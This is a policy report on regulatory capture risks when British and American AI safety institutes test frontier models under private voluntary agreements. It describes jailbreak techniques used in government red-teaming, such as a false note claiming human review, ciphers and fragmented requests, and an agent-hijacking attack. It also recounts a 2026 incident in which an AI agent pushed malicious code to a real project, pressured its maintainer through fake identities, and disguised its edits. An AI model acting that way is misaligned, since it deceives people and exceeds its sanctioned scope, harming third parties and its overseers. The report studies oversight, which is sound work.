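# Regulatory capture risks when AI safety institutes negotiate privately with frontier AI developers

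## The private agreements and the meaning of regulatory capture

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Britain founded one in 2023, and the United States followed after an executive order that year. Both institutes test models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of this testing, called pre-deployment evaluation, takes place before a model is available to the public. The companies give the institutes access under voluntary memoranda that have no legal force and that either side can leave. Much of the information they exchange stays confidential.

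This way of working raises an old worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the officials who oversee it to put its interests ahead of the public's. A separate worry is political control, in which elected politicians or their staff direct what evaluators find or publish. The two can occur together, and one can serve the other, but they leave different evidence and probably need different remedies.

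### Two institutes, five names

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, under a plan that also included a deal with Anthropic, according to IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. The abbreviation "UK AISI" fits both names. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated the new name as a change of purpose.

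Its American counterpart has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The body now appears on its website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls it CAISI throughout, since that name is still the most familiar.

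The American body's job has changed along with its name, and this small organisation now both examines American companies' models and defends those companies' interests overseas. In 2024 its task was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre first of all as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

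### What the agreements contain

The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum that gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release. The memoranda also covered joint research on measuring capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks.

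On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, later disappeared from the agency's website. A government spokesperson described the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

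Washington also has voluntary collective undertakings. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a White House testing framework in August, and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported on safety commitments that six companies made in September.

Both American announcements summarise the agreements without reproducing their text. The British government has published three memoranda in full, all from DSIT in 2025: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*. Testing takes up a small part of each.

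| Company | Published | Work with UK AISI | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 February 2025 | Continued research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems | AI in public services, scientific research, supply chains and infrastructure, help for start-ups |
| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | Possible expansion of an existing partnership, with a new programme for sharing technical information | AI models across government and business, infrastructure, possible participation in "AI Growth Zones" |
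| Google DeepMind | 11 December 2025 | Priority technical access to frontier models, joint research, exchange of information on emerging risks | A possible "Gemini for Government" offer, a version of Gemini for England's national curriculum, automated laboratories, tools for scientists |

All three memoranda are, in the same words, "voluntary, not legally binding". The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months; the other two have no end date. None specifies how long before a launch UK AISI should receive a model, what condition the model should be in, or who may publish the results. The parties may have settled those points elsewhere. The OpenAI memorandum refers to an existing partnership with UK AISI. Google DeepMind has a second, research-only memorandum with the institute, which covers shared data and joint publications, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google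 DeepMind*.

The memoranda give much more detail on what the government hopes to gain from the companies' products, and some of that work has since begun. Anthropic has announced that DSIT chose it to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and presented the project as building on the February 2025 memorandum. So the department that houses the testers of Anthropic's models also relies on one of those models to help people find jobs. Similarly, the Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Anthropic that combines pursuing AI's opportunities with keeping Australians safe.

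The drafters evidently saw the problem. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part neither helps nor hurts the company in competitions for contracts, and neither side intends to create a conflict of interest in future purchasing. These terms protect rival suppliers, but not an evaluator whose bad news about a model would embarrass the minister who has just signed up to use it. That evaluator has an incentive to soften the news, though no published evidence shows that this has happened at UK AISI.

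### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and plans to launch it in a few weeks. The procedure below is the American one, as far as NIST has described it. Joint tests by CAISI and UK AISI suggest that the British procedure is similar.

The developer decides whether to hand over a model, when, and in which version. NIST reported that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps testers because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents reveals little about how much it knows about them. The public sees nothing of this stage unless somebody talks to a journalist. In September 2026, for example, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit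 a model. In October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped a request to American developers not to share unreleased models with the British institute, a story also carried by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Once the model arrives, the institute chooses the tests. CAISI's brief directs it towards national security questions, such as whether the model can help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and outsiders cannot see any part of this process.

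CAISI then reports back to the company in private. In 2024 the plan was to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI, in close collaboration with the British institute. By 2026 NIST described the aim as "voluntary product improvements", along with a clear understanding inside government of what AI can do and where international competition stands. Ministers and officials can learn a lot at this stage without the public learning anything.

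The developer decides what to do with the feedback. Its engineers may fix a weakness before launch, or they may decide that the finding is mistaken or the risk tolerable and launch anyway. An outsider who later finds that the model behaves well cannot tell whether the government's testers contributed to that.

The developer also decides on release, as these agreements give neither institute the power to block or delay a launch. The company's documentation may mention that a government body tested the product, but even an accurate mention can leave the public unaware of the result.

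Publication is the last step, and it may not happen. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under this system, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST's list of the centre's news has far fewer reports. Four entries are assessments of models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese companies. Two more concern joint exercises with UK AISI, at least one of them a pre-deployment evaluation. The comparison is rough, because a news list is not a full catalogue and some of the 40 may have been checks too brief to write up. Even so, CAISI has published more about Chinese models than about the American ones its agreements cover. The American announcements and the British memoranda contain no rule on who clears a report or whether the company reads it first.

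### From Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its best-known form in his 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates "primarily for its benefit". An industry can want subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since its creation in 1938. Voters cannot study and vote on every such measure, so a small group with a lot at stake can often get its way.

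Stigler's article became the standard reference for capture, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Fifty years after its publication, a contributor to ProMarket put overclaiming first among its five main weaknesses.

Stigler's cases fit AI testing rather badly, since a voluntary test doesn't keep rivals out of the market. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss offer a more widely applicable definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as the process, or the result of the process, by which an industry, through its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. The definition covers both written rules and the way officials apply them.

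On this account, capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less valuable, but the public is still better off than it would be with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the arrangement were scrapped or entirely replaced. An institute that softened a few reports but still got dangerous flaws repaired would be weakly captured, and closing it would be a poor response. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish corrosive capture, in which firms get weaker rules or laxer enforcement, from Stigler's cases, in which firms obtain rules that shut out competitors. Corrosive capture is the more likely danger for AI safety institutes, and could take the form of gentler tests or withheld findings.

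Cooperation alone does not meet the definition of capture. Testers need a developer's help to examine an unreleased model, and both the company and the public benefit when the developer fixes a flaw the testers found. Carpenter and Moss argue that a benefit to industry proves very little, because it can come from coincidence, official error or a policy that serves everybody. Even a series of decisions that pleased the companies would not be enough without evidence that the decisions harmed the public and that the companies set out to get them.

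A body with no power to forbid anything may still be worth capturing. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised the railroads. The courts had already cut back its functions, and Olney thought it useful because it satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising very little. It thus became "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Carpenter and Moss warn that the letter records only what one interested observer expected, and is no evidence that the commission behaved that way. But a body needs no legal powers to reassure the public in this way. Legislators who believe that experts are already checking AI models have less reason to pass a law, and a hospital or a school may assume that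 a model has passed a government test merely because it was tested. If the companies could shape what the testers publish, or withhold unfavourable findings, they would gain that reassurance without thorough public scrutiny. A purely advisory body may be more exposed to this risk than a licensing authority, because its findings are all it has to offer the public.

### Money, information and shared culture

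The oldest explanation of capture is material reward. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, lists the usual forms besides bribery. An agency may depend on the firms it oversees for funds. Firms may support legislators, who then put pressure on the agency. Individual officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. In AI, the hope of an industry job is the obvious concern, since developers compete hard for people who know how to test models.

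The second channel is information. Kwak takes the term "information capture" from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who used it for industries that overwhelm an agency with complicated submissions, all of which the law requires it to consider. More broadly, an agency acting in good faith can depend on the firms' facts and lack the means to question them. AI safety institutes have something like the opposite of Wagner's problem, because they receive too little information, but they are no better off. The developer holds the model, the training records and the results of its own tests, and can choose which of them to share. It can also influence the terms of the discussion, such as which risks count as demonstrable or what test score should cause alarm. An evaluator may adopt those terms without ever noticing.

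Kwak's own contribution is the third channel, cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's assumptions without anyone paying or deceiving them. Kwak expects officials to favour the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. Laboratory experiments support these general tendencies. In one, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, players got better offers in a bargaining game if the experimenters had labelled them "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Kwak also describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. When an executive greeted a man he took for one of the visitors,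 the man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's regulator.

The same conditions exist in AI testing. Evaluators and developers' researchers have similar training and read the same papers, and under the Google DeepMind research memorandum they will write some together. Good science is done the same way, so this kind of influence is hard to police. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. The experiments show that group loyalty and status sway people in games for small stakes, but they don't establish how far these sway a professional who has a test result in hand.

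### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think that commentators diagnose capture far too readily, and they set three conditions for anyone who alleges it:

- State what the public interest was, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry acted, and meant to act, to bring the shift about, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

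The first condition is harder to establish than it looks. Kwak describes a 1992 lawsuit in which Barbara Smiley, a Californian, challenged Citibank's credit card late fees. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so Citibank's fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where its card business was based. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. A reasonable person could argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules makes credit cheaper for everyone, even though the case looks like plain capture.

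Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes taking the public interest from the statutes that an elected legislature has passed. That helps little with AI safety institutes, because an executive order created the American one, a cabinet secretary gave it its present form, and the British memoranda rest on ministers' signatures. The obvious substitute is each institute's official task, but governments can rewrite that task, and the US government has. A CAISI official who makes a special effort to help American developers may be doing what the administration asked for. Whether that counts as capture depends on who brought about the new instructions. If the companies lobbied for them, it may be capture. If the White House wanted them for its own reasons, "political control" is the better name. The two will be hard to tell apart in practice, especially since CAISI officials have been asked to report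 informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

To test the second condition, an investigator would need to compare what the testers found with what they published, or the tests they planned with the tests they ran. The third requires evidence of specific acts, such as a threat to withhold the next model or a company's edits to a draft report. The institute and the developer would hold these records, which outsiders cannot read, so outsiders can see only motive and opportunity. Carpenter and Moss compare this position to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrel with his son a few days before the death. The police should question the son, but the quarrel is not enough evidence to convict him.

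## The case for confidential, voluntary access

The case for the present arrangement starts from the institutes' dependence on the developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that in Britain only legislation could end this dependence. A developer that expects its testers to publicize bad findings without warning can stop sending models, and an evaluator cannot protect anyone without a model to test. Testers have benefited considerably from trust. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, date Google DeepMind's cooperation to November 2023, the month the institute opened.

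Relying on trust allows a developer to hold a model back. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, published by eWeek, reported that Anthropic planned to give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, one of its strongest models, only after release. Testers who get a model that late miss the chance to inform changes to its safeguards before launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from a 17-day loss of early access in autumn 2026 that the institute can no longer take its position for granted. Defenders can reply that late access is better than none. By that autumn, UK AISI had Mythos 5.1 and was testing it with its safeguards against hacking switched off.

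UK AISI keeps its testing methods confidential to prevent manipulation, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them. The institute aims to publish a selection of results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. In 2024 AISI also argued that a state body can bring national security expertise to its tests. Findings that rest on such expertise often cannot go into a public report. Confidentiality also matters when a developer has not yet fixed a flaw. If an institute published a working method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot, it would help people who want to misuse the model.

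The official reasons are good grounds for some confidentiality, but they don't justify keeping everything secret or making access voluntary. The danger in publishing an unrepaired flaw mostly ends when the developer repairs it, and the need to hide test questions doesn't extend to every result. The same reasons would apply to an institute that could demand models by law, since bank supervisors have legal powers and still keep what they learn about banks confidential. The case for voluntary access is mainly that, without a law, no other kind is available.

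Defenders also claim that companies tell more to a body that will not expose them, and for this there is some evidence.

### The joint safeguard tests of 2025

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described about a year of work with the two institutes. Anthropic had let both institutes attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received models with full protection and models with none, early prototypes of the defences, documents on how the defences worked and the weaknesses the company already knew about, and the classifiers' scores.

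The testers found that a false note claiming a person had already reviewed a request could get it past the classifiers. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking fragments. Anthropic patched the false-note weakness. It restructured its safeguards in response to one of the testers' universal jailbreaks (methods that each work for many harmful requests), because patching that one jailbreak would not have stopped similar ones.

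In May 2025, UK AISI began working with OpenAI to test safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied unreleased prototypes, model versions without certain guardrails, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for safety. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could continue. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a safeguard, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

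CAISI found two ordinary security holes in ChatGPT Agent. Its staff at first thought the holes were useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack. They then combined the holes with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

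A company is unlikely to publish a list of its known weaknesses, or to send one to an office that might publish it. The 2025 work is therefore decent evidence that confidentiality leads companies to share information they would otherwise withhold. But neither government has tried the same exercise with a legal power to obtain the documents and a duty to keep them secret, so nobody can tell how much of the companies' openness depended on being free to refuse.

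The public learned the details of the examinations from the companies that were examined. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short post published the next day, directed readers to the two companies' websites. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same later that month. Even UK AISI's overall verdict, that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger, appeared in OpenAI's post.

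The companies were fairly candid about their failures. One explained how a one-line lie defeated its classifiers, which a firm that wanted only praise would hardly have done. But they had already fixed most of the flaws they described, and they were using the rest to improve their defences. OpenAI reported that some of UK AISI's findings led to engineering fixes, changes in how it enforces its policies or further training of its classifiers. It did not say how many findings led to nothing. In a post of this kind, a company would have no obvious reason to include a finding that it disputed or could not fix before launch.

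The companies also remain free to ignore a finding. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the news site Transformer, points out that nobody at the developers or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The companies' best answer is their record of fixes. That record is convincing for flaws of this sort, since a security flaw that lets a stranger impersonate a customer is also bad for business. A much harder test would be a finding that a model needs another three months of work when a rival is about to launch, and the published accounts of the 2025 work include no such finding.

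### UK AISI's evaluations in 2026

In 2026 UK AISI published much more under its own name. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, on 7 April. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement.

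UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already moving fast. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of data. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute cautioned that the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, a point The Decoder repeated in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed another simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities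 advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026).

This work was quick and specific, and it was possible only because Anthropic had shared the model. It is weaker evidence of the institute's independence. An evaluator does not need courage to publish a result that matches the developer's announcement, and the institute's results supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was too powerful for general release.

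Other findings reach the public through system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Transformer noticed that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The UK AISI entries support the arrangement, because they show companies publishing flaws that government testers found in their products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number of vulnerabilities found in UK AISI's pre-deployment work in the dozens. The absence of CAISI findings is harder to interpret. CAISI has less money and fewer staff, so it may have found less, or the companies or the government may have preferred to keep its findings out. Developers write their own system cards, and no published term of these agreements requires them to mention a government finding.

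UK AISI itself still publishes only a fraction of what it tests. When Raconteur profiled it, the institute had tested 22 models, which it did not name, and found all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks, but it had published only two detailed evaluations. The institute's own list of posts, which ran to late October 2026, shows more reporting on named models. It has reported on named American models since late 2024, beginning with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, gave results for two Claude models and a pre-release version of a third. Reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra followed in 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how many evaluations the institute has run in total, or why it chose to publish these.

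### A body with nothing to capture

Another defence is that firms have little reason to capture such a body, because it makes no rules that they could persuade it to relax. According to a summary by techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies, the institute calls itself a "supplementary layer of oversight" and says it is not a regulator. It treats its tests as early warnings and does not label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

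Richard Olney's advice to the railroads suggests the natural objection, that a body without powers can still reassure the public on an industry's behalf. The defence that the institutes lack power would also fail if they gained real authority, which some developers seem to want. OpenAI, for instance, argues for a stronger CAISI and for federal leadership in testing the most advanced systems. For now, the defenders' best reply to Olney is what the institutes publish. If UK AISI served mainly to reassure the public, it would withhold facts that the companies would rather not see published, and it learned several such facts in the summer of 2026.

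### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an AI agent must solve a hacking challenge, and had tried seven models in 122 runs. In one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, then created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

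UK AISI went public on 4 August, a week after the discovery, having first notified GitHub. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. It attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

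AISI was similarly frank about its own mistakes. It had deliberately left internet access open, and no one was monitoring the runs in real time. In some runs, staff had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI also conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. The delay looks worse because on 21 July, four days before the behaviour began, AISI had reported that every model in an analysis of its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat, and that one attempt might have succeeded against less secure systems than its own.

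Outside judgements were mixed. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for developers including Google DeepMind, called the experiment good science and the disclosure the right decision, but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

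The institute deserves less credit for candour than a first reading of the August report suggests, because silence would have been risky. GitHub held the evidence, the maintainer had seen the code, and a member of the public had opened it in a secure environment to examine it. Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted to similar incidents only days before, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted, which made it less risky to name them. The institute also presented its own performance favourably. It stressed that it had caught the behaviour through its own procedures, although the alert came from general security monitoring after the damage could have happened.

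The institute's later publications are stronger evidence, since no outsider was about to reveal what they contained. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, then a new OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In October it published a post on why the July incident had happened. The institute's full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six in between 0 and 8 per cent.

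The researchers also reconstructed the July episode. They took the running summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation and separately asked it about the situation. After about four additions, it acknowledged more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so anyway in 3 of 25 runs.

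These findings must have been unwelcome to both companies. During the work, a small number of researchers at the institute and Anthropic analysed the full transcripts under agreed terms, and the two groups discussed their findings. This close contact does not seem to have softened the conclusions. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often, but the researchers declined to credit better training because those models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended). Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

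In August, Anthropic called for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By late October its tone had changed, and it was calling its model's conduct severe, as Arghire reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

The episode also weakens one argument for secrecy. After the August report, the institute's researchers could still read the full reasoning text of every model they tested, including models newer than the one that had caused the trouble. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos 5.1 leaves some doubt, but the unwelcome publicity evidently did not end either company's cooperation. If developers will tolerate this much exposure, the institutes may need less secrecy than their defenders suppose.

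In August the institute could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues now think Mythos 5 used a form of "motivated reasoning", making invalid arguments that its targets were simulated because that conclusion let it finish the task. They suspect the cause is training that favours completing tasks, but concede that their evidence is indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. The institute has promised to share the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so that METR can do its own review.

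## The case that private dealing favours the companies

Critics of private testing expect two opposite harms. Civil-society groups and many academics expect oversight to be too weak, because evaluators who depend on developers for access will judge those developers leniently. Market critics, such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, worry that the largest developers will help write rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Thierer's worry is close to Stigler's original theory.

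### Studies of the industry's influence

Most research on capture in AI policy covers lobbying and public debate, with little on testing. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts held in January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

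| Channel of influence | What it covers | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems, measures and options officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping university research through money, data or computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
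| Status | Officials' deference to technical expertise or to prominent executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, shared events and ties with journalists | 7 |

Most of these experts feared the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. Most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence it had. None described officials identifying with the AI industry in the way Kwak had described in finance.

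Some of what they said applies to testing by analogy. Several complained that companies withhold information about their models, and one complained that companies choose the measures others use to judge safety. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics, where "it feels like you're just losing". But an AI safety institute partly remedies this problem, since it employs people who can check the companies' technical claims. Wei and colleagues suggest fully funding NIST, CAISI's parent agency, so that government relies less on the industry's expertise.

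The study provides little evidence about the institutes' own conduct, because the interviews took place about half a year before the American institute signed its first agreements. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, but a channel that many people notice may not be the one that changes the most decisions. Wei and colleagues also left out private threats because they considered them less relevant in the United States, yet the possibility of a threat is a large part of the problem for a body that needs companies' permission to do its work.

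Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a much darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), urging policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. Seven experts discussed news reports weekly for ten months. They used these discussions and earlier work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries to list 27 mechanisms of capture, including bribery, lobbying and "ethics washing". The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

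The team drew 25 of its 100 articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. For the other 75, it searched Google News over three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the last negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters stories with certain words in the headline, picked out 181 that looked relevant, and sampled 75 of those. Two people read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

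The two readers found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in the 100 articles, and only 11 articles contained none. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common group was evasion of the law, in which companies disregarded existing laws or interpreted them conveniently. These counts depend heavily on judgement and on the choice of articles. Before their discussions, the readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common in 35. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample.

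Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their method was also unlikely to pick up AI safety institutes. None of the three search periods includes August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute. Headlines had to contain a term from a list that included "openai", "google" and "summit" but not "anthropic" or "institute". Their list of capture mechanisms is also very broad. It includes private meetings outside lobbying and regulated channels, which arguably covers the weekly calls in which UK AISI helped OpenAI repair its safeguards.

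### Why an evaluator might stay silent

So neither study documents an evaluator becoming lenient. The civil-society case against the institutes rests on their incentives. To illustrate how those incentives might work, this report uses a small model of its own with invented numbers.

Suppose an institute finds a serious fault in a developer's product and must decide whether to publish. Let B be the value of publishing, V the value of future access to the developer's models, and p the chance that publication will cost the institute that access. The expected cost of publishing is p times V, so the institute publishes only if

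B > p × V

Suppose publishing a finding is worth B = 10 to officials and keeping access is worth V = 40. If they put the probability p of losing access at 0.2, the expected loss is 8 and they publish. If they put it at 0.3, the expected loss is 12 and they stay silent. The decision changes at p = B/V, which is 0.25 here. Officials may therefore stay silent even if the developer has threatened nobody and doesn't know that the finding exists.

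Closer cooperation makes silence more likely. If the institute builds a research programme around one developer's models and V rises to 80, it stays silent whenever p exceeds 0.125. It would still publish its most serious findings, because B is larger for those, but it would hold back moderately serious ones, and outsiders would see only what it published. UK AISI's frankness about Mythos 5 in 2026 is therefore good evidence that it will publish serious findings, but much weaker evidence about whether it will publish minor ones.

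The model assumes that an institute decides as one person would and can weigh candour against access. It also assumes that the institute chooses only once between publishing and staying silent. In practice, officials can delay a report, soften its wording or leave out the developer's name, and they know that one decision affects how developers will treat them next time. If an institute always publishes, developers may stop treating each report as an insult.

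The institute also has less reason to publish if a private warning gets the fault fixed. If the fix provides 6 of the 10 units of value, publication adds only 4, so the institute stays silent at any p above 0.1. Much of the public might approve of that silence.

Civil-society critics have identified a real weakness here, but the silence is not necessarily capture. If V measures what future access is worth to the public, an institute that stays silent at p = 0.3 is choosing correctly on the public's behalf. The public loses only if officials overestimate the danger of losing access, or if they count things that matter only to them, such as prestige, joint papers or a later job. And if no company has asked for anything, the silence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the industry acted and meant to cause the shift.

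Outsiders have very little evidence about p. Anthropic and OpenAI kept cooperating after UK AISI's report of August 2026. The 17-day loss of early access that autumn could look like punishment, but Washington had reportedly asked developers not to share unreleased models, which seems at least as good an explanation.

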